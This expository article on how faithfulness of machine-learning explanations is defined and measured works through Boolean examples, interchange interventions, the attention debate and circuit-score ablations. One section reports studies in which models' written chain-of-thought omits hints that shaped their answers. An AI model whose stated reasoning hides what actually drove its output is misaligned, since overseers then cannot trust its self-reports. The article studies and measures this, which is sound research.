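# Degrees and scope of explanation faithfulness: graded, local and global

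## What is being compared when an explanation is called faithful?

In machine learning, an explanation of a model is faithful when it correctly represents how the model reaches its outputs. A model here is a function that takes an input, such as a loan application or a sentence, and returns an output, such as a refusal or a translation. In a neural network, the function consists of millions or billions of numbers, which training has adjusted to fit data. Anyone with access to the network can list those numbers, and Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) remark in *Causal Abstraction* that the network's low-level workings are, in this sense, fully known. But the list does not help an applicant or the bank understand why the network refused the loan. An explanation is a shorter or plainer account used in place of the list.

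US law requires a lender that turns down an applicant to give its principal reasons in a notice. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that both the rules and their purpose require those reasons to match the actual basis of the model's decision. Developers need the same match when they debug a model, because if they trace an error to the wrong feature, they will repair the wrong thing.

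Faithfulness differs from plausibility, the term Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) use in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* for how convincing people find an explanation. They think a convincing account of the wrong process may be the worst outcome, since a judge who believes it will act on it.

Faithfulness also does not concern the world outside the model. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues that an explanation of a scientific model can accurately report which feature the model relies on and still leave open whether that feature belongs to the phenomenon under study. For example, if a model diagnoses pneumonia from a hospital's stamp on the X-ray, a faithful explanation names the stamp, even though the stamp is not part of the disease.

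A model receives some inputs more often than others, and its input distribution gives the probability of each possible input. A bank in a university town and a bank in a retirement community can run the same model on quite different distributions.

### A small example

Take a model with three yes/no inputs, A, B and C, that computes y = (A and B) or C. The output is yes when C is yes or when A and B are both yes. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model on a task of exactly this form. Suppose someone offers the explanation "y = C". With all eight inputs equally likely, the explanation performs as follows:

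| Inputs considered | Number of inputs | "y = C" is right on | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 8 | 7 | 87.5% |
| "A and B" is false | 6 | 6 | 100% |
| "A and B" is true | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| A and B are yes, C is no | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The explanation fails only in the last row, where the model outputs yes and the rule gives no. With only two possible outputs, this error is as large as it can be, and it is the explanation's worst case.

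All four figures are correct and describe the same explanation of the same model. A clerk who only handles cases where "A and B" is false could rely on "y = C" for years without error, while an auditor could refute it with a single input. Jacovi and Goldberg called for grades of faithfulness instead of a verdict, but a grade still leaves open which of these figures to report. Questions about the degree and scope of faithfulness are largely about that choice.

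### Forms of explanation

The rule "y = C" is a surrogate, a simple model that takes the same inputs as the complex one and returns its own output. Short decision trees and lists of if-then rules are common surrogates. Because a surrogate makes predictions, anyone can compare them with the complex model's predictions on any input.

A feature attribution scores each part of an input by its importance to the output. For the input where A and B are yes and C is no, a sensible attribution would give A and B high scores and C a score near zero. A rationale names a subset of the input without scores, here {A, B}. People often obtain one by keeping the few highest-scoring features of an attribution. Neither form predicts an output by itself. A common remedy, described in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022), is to rerun the model with the named features kept and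 the others set to a baseline value, and to take the result as the explanation's prediction.

Circuits and high-level causal models describe the inside of the network. A circuit is a subset of the network's components that a researcher claims carries out a given behaviour. In the example, it might consist of one unit that becomes active when A and B are both yes, another that passes C along, and a third that joins the two, while hundreds of other units do other things. *Circuit Tracing* draws graphs of such steps for an 18-layer language model. The graphs come from a "replacement model", in which more interpretable components replace parts of the original, so they may not describe the original.

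A high-level causal model is a small program with named steps, together with a map from each step to a place in the network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) describes such a program as a set of input nodes, output nodes, and inner nodes that hold intermediate values. One candidate for the running example has a single inner node, V = (A and B), and an output node, y = (V or C).

### Same outputs, different steps

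How closely an explanation's predictions match the model's outputs is its fidelity. The figures in the table all measure fidelity, which is one part of faithfulness. It cannot be the whole, because two procedures can agree on every output and share none of the steps in between. Consider these two formulas:

- (A and B) or C
- (A or C) and (B or C)

The formulas "(A and B) or C" and "(A or C) and (B or C)" give identical outputs on all eight inputs. A machine that follows the first formula computes "A and B", then outputs true if either that result or C is true, while a machine that follows the second never computes "A and B".

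Jacovi and Goldberg found that much of the literature on explaining language models relied on the contrary assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. They did not judge its merit. The pair of formulas is a counterexample. Sorting is a familiar one from computer science, since many algorithms put a list in order by quite different steps.

The steps matter even when the outputs match, because in practice nobody checks every input, and a substitute that works differently can match the original on familiar data but differ elsewhere. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives an example using transcoders. A transcoder is a substitute for one layer of a network, trained to reproduce the layer's output with few active units at a time. Olah trained one to imitate a layer that computes absolute values, and it learned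 the right mechanism. When he made a single data point recur in about 5% of the training data, the transcoder acquired an extra unit that recognised that point and output a memorised answer, although the original layer does not treat the point specially. Olah presents the note as preliminary, but *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports a related failure in a Boolean toy model whose true circuit the researchers knew. The transcoders reproduced the model's behaviour but replaced multi-step computations with sums of one-step computations, a change that the usual penalty for using many units can reward.

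Agreement on one input is even weaker evidence. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that a circuit can compute a vastly different function from the full model and happen to match it on that input.

### Ablation and interchange interventions

To learn about the steps, researchers change a value inside the network and observe the output. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) gives a small example. A network receives the input (0, 1) and returns −1.2, which counts as false. One of its hidden units has the value −0.34. Changing that unit to 1.34 while keeping the input the same changes the output to 0.48, which counts as true. In the Boolean program meant to explain the network, setting the corresponding variable to true also makes the output true. The program and the network therefore match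 under this intervention as well as in ordinary use.

Ablation replaces part of the input or the network with an uninformative value. Suppose the rationale is {C} for the input where A, B and C are all yes. If we keep C and set A and B to no, the output is still yes, so C is enough. If we instead set only C to no, A and B still produce a yes, so C was not needed. Researchers can test a proposed circuit in the same way, by ablating everything outside it and checking whether the behaviour remains. But a circuit that passes this test may still be unfaithful. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* cites earlier findings that similar masking techniques reached good performance on vision tasks in a network with random weights, which had learned no circuit.

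Choosing an "uninformative" value is also difficult. In the Boolean model, "no" is no more neutral than "yes", and there is no third value to use. In real models, the baseline can change an attribution substantially, according to work that Subhash and colleagues review, and removing features can produce an input unlike the inputs the model normally receives.

An interchange intervention uses only values that the network itself produces. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, a source and a base, and copies one internal value from the source run into the base run. Suppose an explanation says that the network computes "V = A and B, then y = V or C", and that a particular unit holds V. In the base, A, B and C are all no. In the source, A and B are yes and C is no. If the unit holds V, the copied value changes the base output from no to yes. But suppose the network computes "(A or C)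 and (B or C)", and the unit holds "A or C". The copied value is still yes, but "B or C" is no in the base run, so the output stays no. The explanation predicts the wrong output for this intervention, even though it matches the network's ordinary output on all eight possible inputs.

An explanation's interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps whose result it predicts correctly. Eight inputs make 64 ordered pairs of source and base. This explanation predicts the result correctly for 44 of them, so its IIA is a fairly high 69% even though it has the mechanism wrong.

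Researchers use the same test to choose between rival accounts of real networks. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) applies it to GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, as it adds three numbers between 1 and 10. The order of addition doesn't change the sum, but the hypotheses differ on which partial result exists at a given layer, so a swap at that layer can distinguish them. Li and colleagues trained the same network on their Boolean task using only inputs and correct answers, which fit both formulas equally well. It reached 99.7% accuracy, and interchange interventions then indicated that it computes "(A and B) or C" rather than the equivalent formula.

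An older alternative is probing, in which researchers train a separate classifier to read information out of a network's internal values. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) objected that a probe can succeed on a value that plays no causal role in the output. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) support this objection in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*. They built ten simulated systems whose correct explanations are agreed on, made broken versions of each, and tried more than thirty measures on them. The only measures that reliably distinguished valid explanations from broken ones were those that intervened on the system and also disturbed the parts that the explanation leaves out. Because these are idealised systems with hand-made maps between explanation and mechanism, the result is better evidence that comparing outputs is unreliable than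 that interventions will work in large networks. Méloux and colleagues add that even a perfect IIA does not establish that an explanation is faithful, because the test checks only the final output and the intermediate values may still disagree.

### Expected and worst-case error

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, gives a notation that fits all of this. Write f for the model and g for the explanation, both as functions from inputs to outputs. Write d(f(x), g(x)) for the distance between their outputs on the input x, and D for the input distribution. For yes/no outputs the natural distance is 0 when the two agree and 1 when they do not. Then:

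- expected error = E[d(f(x), g(x))], the average distance when x comes from D
- worst-case error = sup d(f(x), g(x)), the largest distance over all x in the domain

("Sup" is short for supremum, which also covers the case where the distances approach an upper limit without reaching it.) An average cannot exceed the largest value that goes into it, so the expected error is never greater than the worst-case error. Any upper bound on the worst-case error therefore also applies to the expected error, under any distribution, but the worst-case error can be large even when the expected error is small.

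For "y = C" with equally likely inputs, the expected error is 1/8 and the worst-case error is 1. The expected error depends on the chosen input distribution, and the worst-case error depends on the chosen domain. If A and B are each yes nine times in ten and C only one time in ten, independently, the one input where the explanation fails has probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, so the explanation is right only 27% of the time. If the domain includes only inputs where "A and B" is false, the worst-case error drops to 0.

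Both errors between "(A and B) or C" and "(A or C) and (B or C)" are zero whatever the distribution, so with ordinary inputs the notation captures only fidelity. To bring in the process, let x stand for a source, a base and a swap between them, f(x) for the network's output after the swap, and g(x) for the output the explanation predicts. The explanation that was right on 44 of the 64 swaps then has an expected error of 20/64, about 0.31, and a worst-case error of 1. Among the published measures that Méloux and colleagues compare, some average the error over interventions and others take the largest error.

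## Is faithfulness a yes-or-no property or a matter of degree?

A single input is enough to refute the rule "y = C" as an account of the model "(A and B) or C". When Jacovi and Goldberg surveyed tests of explanation methods for language models in 2020, they found that researchers mostly worked the same way, looking for one case where a method failed and then calling the method unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg said that this search would always succeed, so researchers learned very little from another success, though they did not say that the counterexamples were mistaken.

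### Three assumptions behind the tests

The field had no standard definition of faithfulness, so each research group tested for the properties it thought a good explanation should have. Jacovi and Goldberg sorted these tests by the assumption each one relies on.

Under the model assumption, two models reason in the same way if and only if they make the same predictions. This supports two tests. An explanation method fails the first if it explains two models differently although their outputs are the same, and a surrogate fails the second if its outputs differ from the model's. But "(A and B) or C" and "(A or C) and (B or C)" always give the same output through different steps, so a method that correctly reported those steps would fail the first test.

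The prediction assumption is that a single model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. An explanation method then fails if its explanation changes while the input and output hardly do. Jacovi and Goldberg note that this test works better for refuting a method than for confirming one, since confirmation might mean checking the entire input space. The test can also refute a correct explanation. For example, when A and B are yes and C is no, the rationale is {A, B}. If C switches to yes and then B switches to no, each step changes one input and the output stays yes, but the final yes comes from C alone, so a faithful rationale has to change in at least one step. Versions of the assumption are still in use. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that robust explanations should help researchers find causally faithful ones, although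 it acknowledges that stability may vary with the criterion of faithfulness.

Heat maps, which colour the words of a text by importance, rely on the linearity assumption that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. The usual test is to erase the words with the highest scores and check whether the decision changes, or to erase those with the lowest scores and check that it does not. The inputs in the three-input model do not contribute independently because, when C is no, A affects the decision only if B is yes.

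Jacovi and Goldberg thought these assumptions were nearly impossible to satisfy fully, and they called a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn". They also argued more generally that an explanation approximates the model and loses information, so it must deviate from the model on some inputs.

What they wanted instead was a formal way to say that a method is "sufficiently faithful" to be useful in practice. They made two proposals about where to look for degrees:

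- **Across models and tasks.** A method might be good enough for judging the sentiment of film reviews and not for answering questions.
- **Across the input space.** A method that fails in general might hold on a neighbourhood of similar inputs, or on a single input, and people could use it there if they had some confidence that it held.

Jacovi and Goldberg left the formal definitions to others.

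### The dispute over attention

A dispute about attention from the year before shows the pattern they had in mind. An attention mechanism gives each word in a text a weight, and the network combines its internal representations of the words in those proportions. Many papers presented the weights as an explanation of the output. Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that if the weights did explain the output, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should produce different predictions.

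Jain and Wallace tested mainly recurrent networks, which process a text word by word. On two sentiment datasets, the rank correlation between the attention weights and a gradient-based measure of importance averaged about 0.4, where 1 is perfect agreement. On a set of newsgroup posts it was about 0.1. In one negative film review, the model attended heavily to the word "waste". Jain and Wallace constructed weights that put the attention on "was" instead, and the output stayed at 0.01. They found many inputs where very different weights changed the output by no more than 0.01.

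Jain and Wallace's own results contain exceptions, though. In a simpler network that transforms each word separately, the correlations on the classification tasks were between 0.65 and 0.81. For hospital records that the model classified as showing diabetes, shifting the attention weights did change the prediction, probably because a few words are enough to determine it. Jain and Wallace reported these exceptions and conceded that how strong a correlation "should" be is subjective, but their title is a general claim about attention.

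Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that attention offers an explanation, not the only one. An average film review in the data has 179 tokens (words or pieces of words), which the network weights and combines into one score, so many different weightings would be expected to give the same score. Jain and Wallace had also set the weights by hand for each input, so nobody had shown that a trained model would produce them.

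Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained second models to match the original's predictions across a whole dataset while attending to different words. They succeeded, but the alternative weights were less extreme than the hand-set ones. They then gave the original and alternative weights to a simpler network that processes each word without its context. On film reviews, that network's F1 score (where 1 is perfect) was 0.905 with the original weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones. On anaemia records, the scores were 0.931 and 0.932, so the alternative weights were just as useful there. Wiegreffe and Pinter excluded two news datasets because a model with equal weights on every word did almost as well as one with learned attention, and attention cannot explain much where it adds little to the model's performance.

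So the answer varies with the dataset, the network and even the output class, as one would expect if faithfulness has degrees across models and tasks. Despite their titles, the two papers agree on much of the evidence. Both found alternative weights, and they disagree mostly about what counts as an explanation. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) judged the debate unlikely to be resolved soon. By 2026 people were having much the same argument about the reasoning that language models write out before they answer.

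### Exact as the ideal, approximate in practice

Geiger and colleagues brought the graded view into mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal steps. In their theory, a small program is an exact abstraction of a network if the two match under every intervention the program is meant to cover. They call this notion "all-or-nothing" and say it rules out the graded one people need in practice. Their approximate version gives a number for how closely the two match, which depends on how the user chooses to compare them, which interventions the user includes and how the user combines the results.

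One of their examples takes a model that adds whole numbers and an explanation that adds only multiples of ten. Rounding the model's inputs and output down to a multiple of ten lets us compare the two. The explanation is right unless the last digits add up to ten or more, in which case it misses the carry and is off by 10. If all pairs of last digits are equally likely, this happens 45% of the time, so the average error is 4.5. That average alone doesn't show that the explanation is exact on just over half of the pairs and off by 10 on the rest, or that every error comes from the missing carry.

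In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) regard the program as a faithful explanation of the network's behaviour under the interventions performed if IIA is 100%. They say that this is uncommon, and that a higher IIA justifies more confidence in the program. Makelov and colleagues had searched GPT-2 for the place where it represents the order of two names in a sentence, and their IIA in one type of layer was at most 4.2%. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure and contrast it with values around 85% in their own work on another model, so they are plainly using a cutoff, although they don't name one.

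### What a yes-or-no verdict is good for

Recent papers seldom attack the graded view outright. Yes-or-no verdicts survive in definitions and in datasets, and there are decent reasons for them.

A claim with a fixed scope is either true or false. "y = C on every input" is false, and "y = C wherever 'A and B' is false" is true. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness in a similar way. An attribution is faithful, relative to a model, a family of interventions and a tolerance, if its scores predict the effects of the interventions within the tolerance and if training has prepared the model for inputs altered in that way. Once these terms are fixed, an attribution is either faithful or not. But faithfulness still varies by degree, because the terms can vary. An attribution that passes at a tight tolerance is more faithful than one that passes only at a loose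 one, and an attribution that passes for a wide family of interventions holds more broadly than one that passes for a narrow family. A definition like this is compatible with what Jacovi and Goldberg asked for, and is arguably one way of providing it.

A threshold also turns a graded score back into a yes-or-no verdict. Geiger and colleagues let the user set a cutoff beyond which the program counts as an approximate abstraction, and an explanation either is or isn't "sufficiently faithful". This seems unavoidable, since a lender either sends the notice or doesn't. Reporting the score still lets a reader with more at stake apply a stricter cutoff to the same evidence.

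For some uses, only a perfectly faithful explanation is good enough. Geiger and colleagues allow that safety may require a perfectly faithful interpretation on some domains of inputs, while perfect faithfulness matters less elsewhere. An explanation can be perfectly faithful on those domains and fail on others, so a user couldn't tell from a single verdict on the whole explanation whether it is faithful where it needs to be.

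The most serious worry is that a graded score lets a wrong explanation pass as "mostly right". The account of the network that computes "(A or C) and (B or C)" had an IIA of 69%, even though the mechanism it described was wrong. That score can easily be misread as the chance that the mechanism is right, or as the share of the mechanism that is right. Jacovi and Goldberg asked for criteria that measure both the extent to which an explanation is faithful and the likelihood that it is, which are different quantities.

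Binary tests also let bad explanations through. Some text classifiers first select a few words and then predict from those words alone. According to Jacovi and Goldberg, in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2021), the literature accepted the selected words as faithful if they were provably the only input to the predicting part. A selection can pass that test and explain nothing, because the selecting part might decide on the answer itself and signal it through the position of the words, for example by choosing words at the start of the text for a positive review and at the end for a negative one. Jacovi and Goldberg checked for such signals by trying to guess the classifiers' decisions from the positions alone. With one method they guessed right 35% of the time on a news dataset with four topics, against 25% by chance. They note that this does not prove the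 classifiers use the signal, only that the definition allows it.

Counterexamples are still useful when faithfulness is graded. The input where A and B are yes and C is no refutes "y = C" as a universal claim and shows which clause is missing. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) holds that a check is worthless unless it can refute the explanation, and that the outcome of the check has degrees because faithfulness does.

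### A degree of what?

Accepting that faithfulness comes in degrees still leaves open how to measure it, as work on written-out reasoning, or chain of thought, shows. In one common test, researchers put a hint in the question, keep the cases where the hint influenced the answer, and check whether the model's reasoning acknowledges it. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports rates from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. Each response gets a yes or a no, so the rate measures how often a model acknowledges the hint, not how faithful any single response is. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) instead compares how strongly each concept in a question affects the answer with how often the model's explanations cite that concept. It gives each question its own score, then averages the scores over a dataset.

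The share of responses rated faithful depends on the classifier. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) ran three classifiers on the same 10,276 responses. A search for explicit mentions of the hint rated 74.4% of them faithful. Adding language models as judges raised the figure to 82.6%, while a separate judge, which required the hint to play a significant part in the reasoning, lowered it to 69.7%. The choice of classifier can also change how models rank. In *Lie to Me*, the combined method gives Qwen3.5-27B 98.9% and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think 71.9%, while the stricter judge gives them 68.3% and 81.0%.

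The problem remains with yes-or-no labels. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) treats faithfulness as binary when it compares faithfulness with correctness, and finds that 185 of 790 chains of reasoning that led to correct answers were unfaithful. But someone has to assign these labels. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined 1,303 released reasoning traces with two sets of labels, and found 56 traces labeled faithful in one set and unfaithful in the other.

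Shanklin and colleagues argue that such disagreements may arise because "accurately represents the model's behaviour" can be defined in several ways and different measures use different definitions, rather than because of errors in measuring one fixed quantity. They prove that any two of three established measures for attributions and rationales can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

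*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025), a paper on networks that process graphs, calls an explanation faithful when it is both sufficient and necessary. It measures the degree of faithfulness as the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is zero whenever either score is zero. When A, B and C are all yes, the rationale {C} is sufficient for the output but not necessary. If we give it a 1 for sufficiency and a 0 for necessity, its degree of faithfulness is 0, while an ordinary average would be one half. A reader learns more from the two separate scores than from either combined figure.

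## What does a faithfulness score measure?

In the three-input example, sufficiency and necessity were yes-or-no matters because the model could only output yes or no. Most networks give each possible output a score, such as a probability, so an evaluator can record how far the score moves when the input changes. Shanklin and colleagues took eight published measures that work this way, all for attributions or rationales, and wrote them in a common form that they call the faithfulness functional. It has three parts:

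- a distribution of comparisons, which determines the changed inputs that the evaluator sets beside the original
- an assessment rule, which turns the model's scores on the original and on a changed input into a grade for the explanation
- an aggregation rule, which combines the grades into one number, usually by averaging them

In symbols, the faithfulness of an explanation e is

Faith(e) = 𝒜[ℓ(ω)], with ω drawn from ν

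where ν is the distribution of comparisons, ω is one comparison, ℓ is the assessment rule and 𝒜 is the aggregation. A choice of all three is a faithfulness specification. Three well-known measures look like this, with s for the model's score, x for the original input and x′ for the changed one:

| Measure | Changed input x′ | Grade (higher is more faithful) | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | x after a random perturbation | −(predicted drop − actual drop)² | mean |
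| Sufficiency | x with only the rationale kept | s(x′) − s(x) | one comparison |
| Comprehensiveness | x with the rationale removed | s(x) − s(x′) | one comparison |

Infidelity applies to attributions. If the perturbation removes some features, the attribution's predicted drop in the score is the sum of those features' importance scores. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual drops. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness apply to rationales. Infidelity and sufficiency are usually reported as losses, where lower is better, so the table reverses their signs.

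The other five measures change one or more of the parts. One measure for heat maps grades each comparison as comprehensiveness does, but removes the top-ranked feature, then the top two, then the top three, and averages the results. Another compares predicted and actual drops, as infidelity does, but reports their correlation, so an attribution whose scores are all ten times too large can have a perfect correlation and a very poor infidelity score.

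### A reversal worked by hand

Suppose a model's score is 0.6·max(A, B) + 0.4·C, where max(A, B) is the larger of A and B. The input to explain is A = B = C = 1, which scores 1. Removing a feature means setting its value to 0.

| Rationale | Loss when only it is kept | Loss when it is removed |
|---|---|---|
| {A} | 0.4 | 0 |
| {C} | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| {A, C} | 0 | 0.4 |
| {A, B} | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Sufficiency ranks {A} above {C} because the model's output drops less when we keep only A than when we keep only C. Comprehensiveness ranks {C} above {A} because the output drops more when we remove C than when we remove A. The two measures disagree because A and B are redundant. A alone is enough for the 0.6, but removing A changes nothing while B is still there. The measures also disagree on rationales with two features, where sufficiency ranks {A, C} above {A, B} and comprehensiveness ranks {A, B} above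 {A, C}.

Shanklin and colleagues prove all their reversals in a single model with four features. The model's score never falls when a feature is switched on, so the reversals do not depend on unusual behavior in the model.

The ranking of two attributions can also reverse under the same measure and model if the evaluator changes how often each combination of features is removed. Suppose two attributions for the same input give features A, B and C the importance scores P = (0, 0, 0.4) and Q = (0.3, 0.3, 0.4). If the evaluator removes one feature at a time, the actual drops are 0, 0 and 0.4. P predicts all three exactly and has an infidelity of 0, while Q has 0.06. But if the evaluator removes every possible combination of features equally often, P misses the 0.6 drop from removing A and B together. Its infidelity rises to 0.10, while Q's falls to 0.05.

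### Disagreement about what to measure

Shanklin and colleagues attribute such disagreements to how people specify faithfulness, not to rival concepts of it or errors in measuring it. Part of their evidence is the eight measures in the functional. All eight are calculated from the model's scores on the original input and the changed ones, which suggests a shared concept. And since the functional reproduces each measure's ranking exactly, the measures define different quantities, so measuring more carefully would not make them agree.

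They also argue, without needing the functional, that a rationale does not come with a statement of what it asserts. {A} can mean "A is nearly enough for this score" or "the score would fall without A". In the example, the first is a fair description and the second is false. Nobody can say how accurate {A} is without first choosing one of these readings, and the general demand for accuracy doesn't determine which one to choose.

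The second argument seems stronger to me than the first.

The functional only covers measures that use the model's scores on the original and changed inputs, which is why all the measures it covers share that standard. Someone who thinks an explanation must match the network's internal steps has a different concept of faithfulness, and a test of those steps would not fit the functional. Shanklin and colleagues allow that such rival concepts are possible, and they limit their conclusion to attributions and rationales. They also leave open whether some choices, such as the value that replaces a removed feature, belong to the specification or to the measurement.

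If the measures differ in specification, the choice between them should depend on what the explanation is for. For example, an applicant looking for an error in a credit file needs to know which single entry would change the decision if corrected, and a measure that keeps only the features named in the explanation does not test that.

### The same three choices inside a network

The functional does not cover tests that intervene inside the network, but these tests involve the same kinds of choice. In the approximate transformation of Geiger and colleagues, the user chooses a similarity measure, a probability distribution over interventions and a summary statistic. These correspond, respectively, to the assessment rule, the distribution of comparisons and the aggregation.

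Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is one faithfulness score. Its similarity measure is 1 if the program and the network give the same final output after a swap and 0 if they do not, and the score is the mean over interchange interventions. Geiger and colleagues note that an earlier definition of approximate abstraction used the largest distance instead of the mean, which gives a worst-case figure.

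*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) illustrates one of these comparisons with an addition problem. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, as it is called in full, is a set of shared tasks and scores for comparing methods. The explanation being tested is that the network stores whether to carry a one. The base is 17 + 25, which needs a carry, and the source is 30 + 47, which does not. If the explanation is right, copying the stored carry value from the source run into the base run makes the network answer 32 instead of 42.

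An explanation's IIA depends heavily on which swaps the evaluator includes. Take again the network that computes "(A or C) and (B or C)" and the mistaken explanation "V = A and B, then y = V or C":

| Swaps included | Number | Predicted correctly | IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source and base are the same input | 8 | 8 | 100% |
| All pairs of inputs | 64 | 44 | 69% |
| Pairs where the explanation predicts a changed output | 12 | 4 | 33% |

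In the first row, the swap changes nothing, so IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy, as Geiger and colleagues point out. Most of the 64 pairs are also easy, because the explanation only has to predict that the output will stay the same. Only the 12 pairs in the last row test the explanation's inner step, and the explanation fails on two thirds of them.

Mueller and colleagues warn that naive sampling can leave out crucial cases, and they choose input pairs that isolate the variable under test. They also discard every pair in which the language model, before any swap, answers either input incorrectly. Their scores therefore describe how the model computes its correct answers, and the researchers leave explaining its mistakes to future work.

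An explanation with almost no content can also get a perfect IIA, because IIA measures whether an explanation's predictions come true, and one that makes few predictions has few chances to be wrong. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* includes an experiment in which GPT-2 small adds three numbers. One of the programs tested as an explanation has a single inner step, which holds the complete sum. It scores 100% at every layer, including early layers where the network has not yet added anything, because the researchers can copy enough of the layer to carry over everything that determines the answer. The programs that specify which two numbers the network adds first are only partly accurate in the middle layers, and the paper then assigns different programs to different inputs.

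### The circuit score

A circuit score puts a number on how much of a behaviour remains when researchers ablate everything outside the circuit. Much of this work uses sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Anna". A language model gives every possible next word a raw score, called a logit, and the logit of "Anna" minus the logit of "Tom" shows how strongly the model prefers the right name. Mueller and colleagues use this difference in a normalised score:

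circuit score = (circuit − fully ablated) / (full model − fully ablated)

Suppose the difference is 5 in the full model and 1 when every component is ablated. A circuit with a difference of 4 then scores (4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.75, so it recovers three quarters of the preference that the components add. The score is 0 if the circuit matches the fully ablated model and 1 if it matches the full model.

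The score can also be above 1 or below 0. A circuit with a difference of 6 scores 1.25, because it prefers "Anna" more strongly than the full model does. This can happen when the circuit omits components that push towards "Tom". A circuit with a difference of 0 scores −0.25, because it does worse than the fully ablated model. A score of 1.25 is better than 1 if the aim is to find components that help with the task, but worse if the aim is to describe the model. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* adopts the second aim and measures unfaithfulness as the score's distance from 1, so 1.25 and 0.75 are equally unfaithful.

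### How the score depends on the ablation

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) examined this dependence in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. They listed six choices researchers make in an ablation experiment, including whether to ablate whole components or only the connections between them, what value to insert, and whether to ablate at every word position. They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same six choices.

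They then rescored a well-known circuit for the name task in GPT-2. Its discoverers had reported a score of 87%, using a simpler ratio that divides the circuit's logit difference by the full model's without subtracting the fully ablated value. (The circuit with a difference of 4 in the example above would score 80% on this ratio instead of 75%.) Ablating connections instead of components raised the score substantially. Ablating at every word position lowered it, and so did inserting values from another sentence instead of average values. Depending on the combination of these choices, the circuit's score ranged from below 0% to above 100%.

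The score even depended on whether averaging or dividing came first. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 8 and 2, and the circuit's are 6 and 3. Averaging first gives 4.5/5, or 90%. Dividing first gives 75% and 150%, which average to 112.5%. The circuit's discoverers had averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they divided first.

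A second experiment suggests that experimental error doesn't explain this. Miller and colleagues used a tiny network compiled from a known program, so they knew its algorithm. At each position in a text, the network outputs the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its connections carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Ablating the connection by substituting its value from another input therefore changes nothing, which implies that it isn't part of the circuit, but ablating it with zeros destroys the information, which implies that it is essential. Three automatic search methods had appeared to miss part of the true circuit, but each perfectly recovered the circuit that matched its own type of ablation.

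Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly determines the task. In the name example, ablating with zeros removes even the machinery the model uses to predict that a name should come next, so the circuit has to include that machinery. Ablating with average values leaves it in place, so the circuit only has to pick the right name. This is close to what Shanklin and colleagues say about rationales, since both tests can be correct, each for its own task.

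### What has changed since 2024

MIB deals with the problem by settling many of the choices in advance. It pairs each input with a fixed counterfactual input, such as the same sentence with a name changed, and takes all replacement values from the run on that input. It also scores each method at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, so that nobody can pick a flattering size. Mueller and colleagues then report two numbers, because they found that researchers had been using "faithfulness" for two different aims:

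- The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of circuit scores as size increases, and higher is better.
- The integrated circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1, and 0 is best.

A circuit score of 1.25 therefore improves a method's CPR but worsens its CMD. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition that used the benchmark, suggests using CPR to find components that help the model do well and CMD to explain the whole algorithm, including unwanted behaviour.

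*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects to CMD because a method that correctly identifies components with strong negative effects will include them in its circuits, which lowers the circuit score and worsens the CMD. The objection is a good one if CMD is supposed to reward finding every influential component, as Mueller and colleagues describe it. But a small circuit full of negative components does behave differently from the model, and CMD correctly measures that difference.

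Using the same ablation for every circuit makes scores comparable, but the scores still depend on which ablation is used. Edge attribution patching, a fast way of estimating how much each connection matters, has a CMD of 0.03 on the name task in GPT-2 when it searches with counterfactual values. With average values the CMD is 0.29, and random circuits get 0.75. Mueller and colleagues expected this, because the benchmark also evaluates circuits with counterfactual values. They trained another model to contain a known circuit, which let them check directly whether a method ranked the true connections above the rest. On that model, searching with average values did slightly better than searching with counterfactual values, at 0.78 against 0.73, where 1 is perfect. This is a modest difference on one small model, but it is a reason not to interpret the large gap in CMD as a gap in how well the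 two versions find the true mechanism.

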